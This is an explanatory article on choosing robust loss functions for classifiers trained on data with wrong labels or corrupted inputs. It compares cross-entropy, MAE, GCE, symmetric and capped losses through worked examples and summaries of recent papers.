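# Choosing a robust training loss when the labels or the inputs may be corrupted

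## Losses, and the places where training data can be corrupted

A robust loss is a training objective meant to keep a few bad examples from spoiling a model. The idea comes from statistics, where a single wildly wrong reading can ruin an average. Large data sets used to train classifiers can contain bad examples because crowd workers mislabel pictures, sensors fail, files get damaged, and people sometimes tamper with the data on purpose. One can find and remove these examples, or leave the data alone and change the loss. In *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out that changing the loss is practical because the network and the training algorithm can stay almost exactly as they were.

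### Training as the lowering of an average

A loss is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits its recorded label. Training reduces the average loss over all examples as far as possible, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the slope of the average loss with respect to each model parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss.

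As a toy example, suppose a clinic wants to predict infection from a single blood reading x, scaled so that 0 is typical. It has records of four patients. The two with readings −2 and −1 were healthy (label 0), and the two with readings 1 and 2 had an infection (label 1). The model is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of infection as 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is the only parameter to learn. The loss is cross-entropy (CE), the standard loss for classification, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label.

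With w = 0, every patient gets a predicted probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 0.693. Each patient contributes (predicted probability − label) × reading to the slope. The four contributions are −1, −0.5, −0.5 and −1, which average −0.75. One gradient descent step with a step size of 1 raises w to 0.75 and lowers the average loss to 0.294.

In that product, a wrong label changes only the bracket, which can never exceed 1 in size, while a wrong input also changes the reading, which has no size limit.

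### Wrong labels

Label noise means that some recorded labels are wrong but the inputs are correct. If a clerk wrongly marks the patient with a reading of 2 as healthy, that patient contributes +1 to the starting slope instead of −1. Training then settles at about w = 0.42. High readings still indicate infection, but less strongly than they should.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the definitions that most later work uses. Noise is uniform when every label has the same chance η of being wrong and each wrong label is equally likely. With ten classes and η = 30%, any particular wrong label appears 3.3% of the time. Noise is class-dependent when the chance of an error, and the label that replaces the true one, depend only on the true class. In medical studies, for example, control subjects are more likely to be mislabelled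 than patients. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) simulate this in *Restricted Minimum Error Entropy Criterion for Robust Classification* by flipping labels in only one of the two classes. Noise is input-dependent when the chance of an error varies between examples of the same class, as when an annotator reads a hurried 7 as a 1 but labels neat 7s correctly.

Input-dependent noise is probably the most common kind in practice and is the hardest to generalize about, but it isn't necessarily the most harmful. Li and colleagues note that a mislabelled example near the boundary between two classes does less damage than one far from it. Zhang and Sabuncu describe what they call open-set noise, which the three definitions leave out. In this case, an image belongs to none of the listed classes, so no recorded label could have been right.

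The contamination rate is the share of examples that are corrupted, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which set of examples it is measured over. For example, flipping 30% of the labels in a class that holds half the data corrupts 15% of the whole dataset.

### Wrong inputs

Input corruption means that the recorded inputs are wrong but the labels are right. Some papers call it attribute noise or feature noise. Its forms have less in common with each other than the forms of label noise do.

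Gross outliers are inputs that lie far from the clean data. Li and colleagues create them by starting with clean training inputs that have a variance of 1 in each dimension, then replacing a random selection with draws from a distribution whose variance is anywhere from 5 to 1,000. At the top of that range, a typical corrupted value lies about 32 standard deviations from the centre of the clean data. Small measurement errors, such as those from a slightly noisy sensor, shift every input a little, and no single example looks odd. Deliberately chosen changes, called adversarial perturbations, may also be small, but an attacker picks their direction. For instance, the fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel of an image by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

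In the toy example, suppose the reading of 2 is recorded as −20, with the correct label "infected". This record contributes +10 to the starting slope, so the average becomes +2 and the first step takes w to −2. Later steps undo part of this change, but training settles at about w = −0.11, and the finished model associates high readings with health. This example was chosen to show harm; an error that produced +20 would have pushed w in the right direction. Statisticians say that an example this far from the rest has leverage.

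A training pair doesn't show how it was corrupted. If a photograph of a cat has the label "dog", someone may have mislabelled it or the image files may have been mixed up, and any loss has the same value in both cases. If input corruption only swapped one ordinary input for another, it would be hard to distinguish from label noise. It becomes a separate problem when the corrupted inputs fall in regions where clean inputs don't occur.

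#### Corruption in training and corruption at test time

All of this concerns training data. A model can also be trained on clean data and receive corrupted inputs only when it is in use. Papers use "robustness to input noise" for both situations, but they are different problems. The loss is used only during training, so it can help with later corruption only through the parameters the model has learned.

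Li and colleagues corrupt the training set and keep the test set clean to measure whether bad examples damage what the model learns. Researchers who study adversarial attacks usually test instead whether a trained model holds up when someone alters the images it has to classify. However, adversarial training, the dominant defence against such attacks, deliberately adds altered images to the training data.

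Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, propose a single loss against both label noise and adversarial attacks. In their attack experiment, they trained networks only on adversarial images of handwritten digits, then measured accuracy on clean and attacked test digits. When the attack was projected gradient descent, which alters an image in many small steps, plain cross-entropy scored above 97% on attacked digits but 65.2% on clean ones. Because every training image was adversarial, the experiment is at best indirect evidence about the effect of a few bad inputs in an otherwise clean training set.

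#### The mixture model

Statisticians have a standard way of writing "mostly good data with some bad data in it". If G is the distribution of clean examples, the training data come from

(1 − ε)·G + ε·H,

where ε is the contamination rate and H may be any distribution at all. The analyst makes no assumption about what the bad examples look like, only about how many there are. Uniform label noise fits this form with a very tame H. The gross outliers of Li and colleagues fit it with a wild one. Small measurement errors do not fit it usefully, because they touch every example and push ε to 1, and the same goes for a training set made up entirely of attacked images.

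Jana and Ghosh use a version in which H puts all its weight on one input. Only the distribution of inputs changes, so the label at that input still follows the true rule. In Li and colleagues' version, the new input keeps the label of the input it replaced. "Contaminated features" can therefore mean an unusual input with a label that follows the true rule, or an unusual input with a label that belongs to another input. The record of −20 marked "infected" is the second kind, and there is no reason to expect a result about one kind to hold for the other.

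### The losses

The oldest robust losses come from regression, where the model predicts a number. Here, r is the difference between the recorded value and the predicted one.

- Squared error is r².
- Absolute error is |r|.
- Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is r²/2 while |r| is at most some threshold δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) beyond it.

Five thermometer readings of 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22 degrees have a mean of 20.4 and a median of 20. If someone types 220 instead of 22, the mean rises to 60 but the median stays at 20. The mean is the number that minimises squared error, and the median minimises absolute error. An example's influence on the fit depends on the slope of the loss, which grows in proportion to the error under squared error but stays constant under absolute error. Huber loss behaves like squared error for small errors and like absolute error for large ones.

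In classification, the model predicts a probability for each class. We write p for the probability it gives to the recorded label.

- Cross-entropy is −ln p.
- Mean absolute error on probabilities (MAE) is 2 − 2p.
- Squared error on probabilities is 2(1 − p)² when there are two classes.
- Generalized cross-entropy (GCE), which Zhang and Sabuncu introduced, is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0 it turns into cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it equals 1 − p, which is MAE up to a factor of 2.
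- C-Loss, for two classes, is 1 − exp(−(1 − p)²/(2σ²)), where the width σ decides which errors count as large.

C-Loss comes from correntropy, a measure of similarity that scores an error with a Gaussian bell curve. According to Singh, Pokharel and Principe (2014), in *The C-loss function for pattern classification*, it acts like squared error on examples with small errors, but only counts outliers and other hard cases, regardless of how wrong they are. *Correntropy Maximization via ADMM* (2016), which applies correntropy to separating the materials mixed together in hyperspectral images, likewise says that the criterion responds only to errors within a region whose size the curve's width controls.

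The S-divergence loss of Jana and Ghosh has two settings, β and λ, and is the least transparent of the group. Define A = 1 + λ(1 − β) and B = β − λ(1 − β), and choose the settings so that both are positive. The loss for one example is then

(1/A)·Σ pⱼ^(1+β) − ((1+β)/(AB))·p^B + 1/B,

where the sum runs over the probabilities pⱼ of all the classes. (The simplified formula that Jana and Ghosh give for programming adds the constant 1/B once per class, which shifts the value but leaves the gradient alone.) Cross-entropy is the limit as both settings go to 0. Putting β = 0 with λ between −1 and 0 makes the sum equal to 1, and what remains is exactly GCE with q = −λ, multiplied by 1/(1 − q). Since Jana and Ghosh recommend β of at most 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5, the new loss in its recommended range is a fairly close relative of GCE, at least for values of λ short of −1.

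The table gives the value of each loss for two classes when the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.01. The last two columns give the pull, which is the size of the loss's slope with respect to the model's raw score. The model turns this score (wx in the toy example) into a probability. GCE uses q = 0.7, C-Loss uses σ = 0.5, and the S-divergence loss uses β = 0.1 and λ = −0.5.

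| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Upper limit | Pull at 0.5 | Pull at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.693 | 4.605 | none | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| MAE | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.980 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| Squared error | 0.020 | 0.500 | 1.960 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.039 |
| GCE | 0.102 | 0.549 | 1.372 | 1.429 | 0.308 | 0.039 |
| C-Loss | 0.020 | 0.393 | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.303 | 0.006 |
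| S-divergence | 0.150 | 1.031 | 3.339 | 3.636 | 0.683 | 0.165 |

Values should be compared only along a row, because the rows are on different scales and multiplying a loss by a constant changes only the size of the steps. Cross-entropy is the only loss in the table without an upper limit. The others are bounded, meaning they cannot exceed a fixed value however wrong the prediction is. MAE and squared error are bounded here only because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The same two formulas have no upper limit when applied to a temperature, so a paper's claim that "absolute error" is robust is ambiguous unless it says what the error is in.

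The last two columns concern a different property. A loss is redescending if its slope falls back towards zero as the error r grows. Many losses are both bounded and redescending, but some redescending losses are unbounded. The slope of the Cauchy loss, ln(1 + r²/c²), falls towards zero for large r, but the loss itself grows without limit, as *Marine Animal Classification with Correntropy Loss Based Multi-view Learning* (2017) notes when comparing it with correntropy. Huber loss is neither bounded nor redescending, because its slope levels off at a nonzero value.

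Zhang and Sabuncu say that MAE treats every example equally, whereas in the table its pull falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Both are right, because Zhang and Sabuncu take the slope with respect to the probability and the table takes it with respect to the raw score. Per unit of probability, at p = 0.01, cross-entropy weights an example by 1/p = 100, GCE weights it by about 4, and MAE gives it the same weight as any other example. But a probability near 0 barely moves when the raw score changes, and the loss affects the parameters only through the score. Measured with respect to the score, every bounded loss in the table is redescending. Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated GCE, which is flat below a chosen probability, so examples there have no pull. They use a threshold of 0.5, which in a ten-class problem would exclude most of the data at the start of training, so they decide which examples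 to drop as training proceeds.

### Whether one kind of resistance brings the other

Most of these losses are considered robust because of results on wrong labels. Ghosh and colleagues proved their main results for symmetric losses, whose values over all possible labels add up to a constant, and all of those results concern label noise. More recently, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general recipe for making a loss symmetric and compares the resulting losses with earlier ones on uniform, class-dependent and naturally occurring label noise.

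A loss that resists wrong labels may also resist wrong inputs. Li and colleagues argue that outliers of both kinds do harm because an unbounded loss assigns them huge values, which a bounded loss prevents. Jana and Ghosh also offer one objective for both, but in their analysis protection against strange inputs also requires the network's gradients to stay under control, which the choice of loss does not guarantee.

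The toy example gives a reason for doubt. A redescending loss reduces an example's influence only once the model assigns that example a low probability. Training began at w = 0, where the reading of −20 had a probability of 0.5, like every other reading. The table shows that at 0.5 MAE has the same size gradient as cross-entropy, so the first step with MAE would still have taken w to −2.

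## Choosing a loss when labels are wrong

When the loss is symmetric and the label noise is uniform, a short calculation shows that wrong labels don't change which model is best. But the calculation leaves out much of what happens when a network trains on annotators' actual mistakes.

### Why a symmetric loss tolerates uniform noise

Ghosh and colleagues proved this result for risk, which is a model's average loss over the whole population of examples, not just the training set.

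Take one input with true label y, and write L(k) for the loss of the model's prediction there if the recorded label is k. Under uniform noise with K classes, the recorded label is y with probability 1 − η, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels has probability η/(K − 1). The expected loss at this input is

(1 − η)·L(y) + η/(K − 1) · (sum of L(k) over the wrong labels).

For a symmetric loss, the values over all K labels add up to a constant C, so the sum over the wrong labels is C − L(y). Substituting this gives

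(1 − η − η/(K − 1))·L(y) + ηC/(K − 1).

The bracket simplifies to 1 − ηK/(K − 1). Averaging over all inputs then gives

noisy risk = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · clean risk + ηC/(K − 1).

The last term is the same for every model, and the multiplier is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K. So in that range, the model with the lowest noisy risk also has the lowest clean risk.

With 10 classes and 40% of labels wrong, the multiplier is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9, or about 0.556. For MAE, C is 18, so the added constant is 0.4 × 18/9 = 0.8. A perfect model has a clean risk of 0 and a noisy risk of 0.8. A model that always gives the true class a probability of 0.7 has a clean risk of 0.6 and a noisy risk of 1.13. For a model that spreads its probability evenly, both risks are 1.8. The noise shrinks the differences in risk between models but keeps their order. At 90% noise, the multiplier is zero and all models have the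 same noisy risk.

Cross-entropy has no such constant. Its sum over the ten labels is 23 for a uniform prediction, but about 42 for a prediction that gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. Label noise therefore adds a penalty on confident predictions. In the 40% example, noisy cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each other class 0.044.

### What the proof assumes

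Even that hedged prediction gives the right class the highest probability. With unlimited data and a model that can output any probabilities at any input, cross-entropy also leads to the right decisions under uniform noise. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson prove this for two classes and a wide range of losses in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*. So in theory, the loss's symmetry matters for accuracy only when the model is too simple to fit the noisy probabilities everywhere.

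The proof averages over every label an input might have received, but a training set usually has only one label per input. A network large enough to memorise the set can therefore reach zero average MAE by reproducing every label, including the false ones. The proof also assumes that training finds the model with the lowest risk, which gradient descent on a deep network may not do.

The remaining assumption is that the noise is uniform. If the noise rate varies between inputs but all wrong labels stay equally likely, the multiplier varies too, so training minimises a reweighted version of the clean risk. This is harmless if a single model is best at every input, but a simple model may have to do worse on some inputs to do better on others, and the noise changes how much each input counts.

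When some wrong labels are more likely than others, their losses have different weights and can no longer be combined into C − L(y). *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a weaker guarantee, a bound on the damage from class-dependent and input-dependent noise, which is zero for MAE. The guarantee requires that the true label remain the most likely recorded label at every input and that some available model reach the lowest possible clean loss.

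That second condition fails when the classes overlap. Suppose 55% of patients with certain readings have a bacterial infection and 45% have a viral one, and a clerk records 30% of the bacterial cases as viral but records every viral case correctly. Then 61.5% of these patients will be recorded as viral. A model trained only on these records will predict "viral", whatever loss is used. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that uniform noise is the only kind that leaves the best guess unchanged whatever the clean data look like. *Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2025) similarly concludes that noise-tolerant losses are rare and that most noise models have none.

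### Convex losses and the unhinged loss

For simple models, the choice of loss can matter a great deal even under uniform noise. In 2010 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio studied linear models with two classes, trained with convex losses that fall towards zero as the model's score moves further to the correct side. A loss is convex if its curve never bends downwards as the score changes, and cross-entropy meets both conditions. They proved that for any such loss and any noise rate above zero, there are data that a straight line separates perfectly, but on which the model trained with noisy labels does no better than random guessing.

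A version of the clinic example shows how this happens. Each patient now has two readings, and the model's score is w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second. A positive score means "infected". The table lists three types of infected patient. Each has a matching healthy type with the signs of both readings reversed, so a positive w₁ and a w₂ of zero would classify everyone correctly. A clerk then flips 10% of the labels at random.

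| Readings | Share of infected patients | Score after training with cross-entropy | Score after training with the unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 25% | 2.45 | 0.212 |
| 0.02, 0.1 | 25% | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| 0.02, −0.02 | 50% | −0.14 | 0.004 |

Training with cross-entropy gives w₁ = 2.45 and w₂ = 9.3, and the resulting model gets half of the patients wrong. A large w₁ would produce a very large loss on the mislabelled patients whose first reading is 1, so w₁ stays small. The second weight has no effect on those patients, so it can grow, which lowers the loss on patients with a second reading of 0.1 but raises it on those with −0.02.

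The last column uses the unhinged loss, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed. For a score v, the loss is 1 − v when the recorded label is "infected" and 1 + v when it is "healthy". The two add up to 2, so the loss is symmetric. It is also convex, and the negative result does not apply to it because it has no lower limit. A patient far on the correct side has a negative loss, which offsets the penalty for a mislabelled patient with the same readings. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that, apart from rescaling and shifting, no other convex loss is symmetric.

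Because the loss has no lower limit, the weights would grow forever without some restraint, such as a penalty on their size. With the penalty, the best weights are proportional to the difference between the average readings of the two classes, and uniform noise only shrinks them by a factor of 1 − 2η. The result is an old and rather crude classifier that assigns each patient to the class with the nearer average. It works in the example, but it can misclassify clean data that logistic regression would separate. Support vector machines turn into the same classifier when the penalty on their weights is strong enough, so heavy regularisation gives them the same resistance to noise and the same weakness on clean data. Squared error on the raw score isn't symmetric, but it also tolerates uniform noise in linear models.

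### GCE and slow learning

GCE relaxes exact symmetry to make training easier. The slope of (1 − p^q)/q with respect to p is −p^(q−1), which is p^q times the slope of the cross-entropy loss, −ln p. Both losses depend on the network's parameters only through p, so an example's GCE gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q.

Suppose a half-trained network recognises a cat and gives the false label "dog" a probability of p = 0.01. With q = 0.7, this multiplier is about 0.04, so the example has about 4% of the effect under GCE that it would have under cross-entropy. A correctly labelled example at p = 0.9 has about 93% of its cross-entropy effect.

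Some robust losses multiply the cross-entropy gradient by a factor that falls as p, the probability the network gives the label, falls. For MAE, written as 1 − p, this multiplier is p itself. The multiplier can reduce the influence of wrong labels, but p is also low for a correct label that the network has yet to learn. At the start of training, each of K classes gets a probability of roughly 1/K, so the multiplier shrinks as the number of classes grows.

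| Number of classes | Starting p | GCE multiplier (q = 0.7) | MAE multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Random starting scores make the problem somewhat worse. An approximation in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) puts the initial probability of a typical example's label at about 0.006 in a 100-class problem, instead of 0.01.

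Their experiments on clean data show the effect without any label noise to confuse it. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with cross-entropy, GCE and MAE reached test accuracies of 93.0%, 92.8% and 91.9%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 9.9%. With MAE, accuracy was only 10.3% even on the training images, so the network had barely learned anything. Ou and Zhang had rescaled the losses so that the largest weight any example could have was the same for each, which suggests that a higher learning rate alone would not have rescued MAE. They had also tuned the other losses' settings on CIFAR-100, and GCE's good result there depends partly on that. (A low starting probability can hold back a rare class too.)

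### Robustness as a matter of pace

Ou and Zhang use the same multipliers to explain why robust losses work. They split each example's gradient into a direction, which is the same for cross-entropy, GCE and MAE, and a weight, which differs. The direction always raises the score of the recorded label relative to the other classes. The weight is 1 − p for cross-entropy, p^q(1 − p) for GCE and p(1 − p) for MAE. Cross-entropy therefore gives the most weight to the examples the network gets most badly wrong. MAE gives the most weight to examples at p = 0.5, and GCE with q = 0.7 gives the most to those near p = 0.41.

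Correctly labelled examples of a class share features, so they reinforce one another, and the probabilities the model assigns to their labels generally rise early in training. Examples with false labels conflict with them, and their probabilities tend to stay low or even fall. A robust loss then widens this gap because it gives more weight to the examples whose probabilities have begun to rise and almost none to the rest. But if the loss gives all examples tiny weights at the start, no gap opens before the learning rate decays, as happened with MAE on CIFAR-100.

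Normalized cross-entropy, which divides cross-entropy by its sum over all labels to make it symmetric, can fail in the opposite way. Its weights start high but shrink so fast that training stalls, and it reached only 29.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. Combining it with MAE reached 68.3%, since each loss keeps learning going while the other is weak. You can't predict these differences from the symmetry proof, because all three losses are symmetric.

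If robustness depends on pace, it should also depend on the learning-rate schedule, and Ou and Zhang report that it does. By changing only the schedule, they made robust losses vulnerable to label noise and made cross-entropy look robust. A comparison of losses under a single schedule may therefore partly reflect how well the schedule suits each loss. The stopping point also matters. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) plots test accuracy during training on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of label noise. With GCE, accuracy rises quickly at first, then levels off or falls in several of the noise settings. The small multiplier delays memorisation but doesn't prevent it, because a false label's weight grows as its probability rises.

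### Clipping the gradient

Many training programs already limit the influence of extreme examples through gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) found in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping does not, in general, help with false labels.

"Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?" shows that, for a linear model trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to replacing the loss with one that becomes linear where its slope would exceed a threshold, as Huber loss does. The new loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's argument applies and label noise can still reduce the model to random guessing. The reason is fairly clear from the toy example, where cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the score never exceeds 1 in size and the harm comes from moderate gradients that persist. Ordinary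 training clips the average gradient of a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative influence of true and false labels within it.

Menon and colleagues propose clipping only the loss's slope with respect to the labelled class's probability p, which for cross-entropy has magnitude 1/p. With a cap of 10, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy for p above 0.1 and a straight line in p below that, so it is bounded. Below the threshold, an example's gradient is 10p times its cross-entropy gradient. At p = 0.01 the multiplier is 0.1, compared with 0.04 for GCE. In a ten-class problem, p typically starts near 0.1, so early training is nearly as fast as with cross-entropy.

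The guarantee is weaker than the one for symmetric losses. Under uniform noise, the model that is best on clean data may not have the lowest possible noisy risk, but its noisy risk exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed amount. Menon and colleagues point out that only a linear loss could reduce that amount to zero.

### Losses from 2025 and 2026

More recent losses are designed to stay close to symmetry while learning faster than MAE. Wang and colleagues measure this closeness with the variation ratio, which is the steepest slope of the loss with respect to p divided by the shallowest. The ratio is 1 for MAE and infinite for cross-entropy and GCE, because their slopes grow without limit as p approaches 0.

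They prove that a loss tolerates noise if its ratio is at most the probability of the true label divided by the probability of the most likely wrong label. With 10 classes and 80% uniform noise, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8/9, so the ratio can be up to 2.25. One of their losses, −ln(p + a), has a ratio of (1 + a)/a, which meets this condition when a is at least 0.8. Like the other results that require a flexible model, this one describes the best predictions at each input, not what a network will learn from a finite sample.

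The limit loosens as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes and the same 80% noise, it is about 25, which allows a to be as low as 0.042. A correct example at p = 0.01 then gets 19% of its cross-entropy gradient, compared with 4% under GCE. But the limit is looser only because uniform noise spreads the errors over 99 wrong labels. If annotators confuse one class with a single similar class 40% of the time, the limit is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 regardless of the number of classes, and the loss has to be almost as slow as MAE.

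Wang and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise, test accuracy fell late in training with cross-entropy but fell much less with their losses that had small ratios. They also warn that too small a ratio can make the data hard to fit.

Hu and Ma build losses from functions of a single probability. One of their constructions takes any loss L and subtracts a multiple of its average over the other labels:

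L(recorded label) − τ · (average of L over the other K − 1 labels).

Summed over all K possible recorded labels, this equals 1 − τ times the original sum, so setting τ = 1 makes any loss symmetric. Starting from cross-entropy with two classes, the result is −ln p + ln(1 − p), which is minus the raw score, or the unhinged loss without its constant.

Hu and Ma's other construction compares the recorded class with each of the remaining classes in pairs. It is based on a guess about how networks memorise wrong labels. If a network learns an irrelevant feature from cats labelled "dog", that feature may also raise the probability of other wrong classes. Hu and Ma tested both constructions on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the CIFAR photographs with new labels from crowd workers, including their ordinary mistakes. A balanced combination of the two constructions was more accurate than either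 alone. This supports combining them but is only indirect evidence for the guess about shared features.

A more drastic approach is to stop learning from hard examples. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) studies two such losses. Piecewise-zero loss applies the idea of truncated GCE to cross-entropy by setting the loss to zero whenever p is at or below a cutoff. Blurry loss is −p^γ·ln p, whose slope changes sign at p = e^(−1/γ). Below that point, which is 0.135 for γ = 0.5, training pushes the network away from the recorded label.

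Correct labels have low probabilities too at the start of training, so Pellegrino and colleagues train with cross-entropy for one epoch (one pass through the data) before switching to piecewise-zero loss. Their networks for the CIFAR images had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so one epoch was probably enough to separate many easy examples from hard ones. A network trained from scratch may need longer.

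The tests covered four image sets with 10% to 40% uniform label noise, along with CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. They mainly measured how well the trained network helped to find the false labels, not how accurately it classified new images. The two losses beat GCE and a more recent method in nearly all tests. However, Pellegrino and colleagues searched for the best γ and cutoff on each problem, while they used recommended settings for the competing methods, such as q = 0.7 for GCE. Some of the advantage may come from that extra tuning.

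### Training as if the labels were right

Zhu and colleagues argue that, in an important sense, it is hard to do much better than ignoring the noise. Their theory concerns the simplest method, which picks the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels. Counting mistakes is a symmetric loss, because any prediction is wrong for exactly K − 1 of the K possible labels. The symmetry result therefore already covers this method under uniform noise, and their theory extends to noise that depends on the input.

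The relative signal strength at an input is the best class's lead over another class in the noisy labels, divided by its lead over that class in the clean labels, taken for the class where this ratio is smallest. Under uniform noise, it equals the multiplier from the symmetry proof, which is 0.556 in the ten-class example. It is zero where the noise changes the best guess, as for the patients with two kinds of infection.

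Let m be the share of inputs where the ratio may be κ or less, n the number of training examples, and V a measure of how flexible the classifier is. Compared with the best possible classifier, the plain method's extra error rate is then at most

m + a term that shrinks like (1/κ)·√(V/n), ignoring logarithms.

No method can guarantee an extra error much below (K − 1)/K · m plus a term that shrinks like (1/κ)·√(1/n). The plain method's guarantee nearly matches this limit, which is why Zhu and colleagues call the method nearly minimax optimal.

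"Minimax" refers to the worst case over all noise problems with the same m and κ, so another method can still do better on a particular data set, or by using extra knowledge about how the errors arise. The upper limit also assumes that the candidate classifiers include the best one for the noisy labels, and that one can find the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. Finding it is usually impractical, so people minimise cross-entropy instead. For a large network, V is so big that the limit is nearly uninformative. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such networks overfit when trained end to end on noisy labels.

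The practical proposal is to keep V small by freezing a network pretrained on images without labels and training only a logistic regression on its outputs, with ordinary cross-entropy. Most tests used DINOv2, a large vision model, as the frozen network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 99.1% with 50% uniform noise and collapsed to 10% only at 90% noise, the threshold in the symmetry proof. When half the labels were wrong in a way that depended on the image, accuracy was only 74.7%.

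The next table shows test accuracy after training on CIFAR-N, whose label errors were made by human annotators. For CIFAR-10N, "majority" uses the most common of three annotators' labels, and "worst" uses a wrong label if any of the three gave one. ProMix, a specialised noisy-label method, led the public ranking when Zhu and colleagues made the comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10N majority (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
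|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 97.65 | 96.34 | 73.79 |
| Features learned from CIFAR images, cross-entropy | 91.78 | 87.84 | 57.95 |
| DINOv2 features, cross-entropy | 98.69 | 95.71 | 83.17 |
| DINOv2 features, MAE | 99.04 | 95.55 | 82.55 |
| DINOv2 features, sigmoid loss (symmetric) | 98.86 | 96.66 | 82.03 |

Noise-ignorant training on DINOv2 features beat ProMix in two of the three comparisons, by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N. But much of that gain came from DINOv2's pretraining on a huge number of other images. The same procedure scored well below ProMix in all three comparisons when the features came from a smaller network pretrained only on unlabelled CIFAR images. The DINOv2 result is therefore weak evidence that ignoring label noise works better than accounting for it.

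The last three rows are more useful for choosing a loss, because only the loss differs between them. The best and worst differ by 0.35 points in the first column and a little over 1 point in each of the others, and no loss is best in more than one column. Once the features are good and frozen, the choice between cross-entropy and these symmetric losses hardly matters.

The choice of loss can matter more when the whole network learns from the noisy labels. Using a smaller version of DINOv2, Zhu and colleagues trained the logistic regression first and then the whole network. The second step raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean CIFAR-10 labels, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst CIFAR-10N labels. Someone with good pretrained features and suspect labels should probably try freezing the features before trying a new loss.

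## Why the same loss can fail when inputs are wrong

In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the input's components. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

(slope of the loss with respect to the score) × (input).

As in the clinic example, a wrong label changes only the slope of the loss, while a wrong input changes the input factor in the gradient and usually the slope as well, because the score depends on the input. Robust losses limit the slope, but no loss limits the input, so an input that is a thousand times too large can produce a large gradient even when the slope is small. A redescending loss helps only if its slope shrinks faster than the input grows, which depends on the model's current weights.

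### Ten points and a line

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to the ten points (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (10, 10). Any of the regression losses gives a slope w of 1. Then someone mistypes one of the 5s in the point (5, 5) as 500. This gives (5, 500) if the output is wrong and (500, 5) if the input is wrong. The table shows the slope with the lowest total loss in each case.

| Loss | Clean points | (5, 5) becomes (5, 500) | (5, 5) becomes (500, 5) |
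|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 7.43 | 0.011 |
| Huber loss (δ = 1) | 1 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Absolute error capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Least squares fails in both cases. Its slope is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x², which is 2,860/385 with the wrong output and 2,860/250,360 with the wrong input.

Absolute error works perfectly for the wrong output but very badly for the wrong input. A point's absolute error is |y − wx|, which equals x·|y/x − w| when x is positive. The slope that minimizes the total error is therefore the median of the ratios y/x, weighted by x. The nine good points all have a ratio of 1, and their weights add up to 50. The point (5, 500) has a ratio of 100 but a weight of only 5, so the median stays at 1. The point (500, 5) has a ratio of 0.01 and a weight of 500, ten times that of the other points combined, so the median falls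 to 0.01.

The failure is also abrupt. As long as the wrong input is below 50, the slope stays at exactly 1. At 51 it drops to 5/51, or about 0.1.

In theory, capping each absolute error at 1 removes this problem. At a slope of 1, the good points have no error and the bad one adds 1, so the total is 1. At a slope of 0.01, the bad point adds nothing, but (1, 1) adds 0.99 and the other eight good points add 1 each, for a total of 8.99. Even if someone replaced four of the ten points with arbitrary numbers, the slope with the lowest total would stay within 0.2 of 1.

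However, the total is no longer convex, so training may not find its lowest point. With (500, 5) in the data, the total has a narrow dip around a slope of 0.01. If training moves downhill in tiny steps, it ends at 0.01 when it starts between 0 and 0.012, and at 1 when it starts between 0.012 and 2. At any other starting slope, every error is at its cap, so the total is flat and the slope doesn't change.

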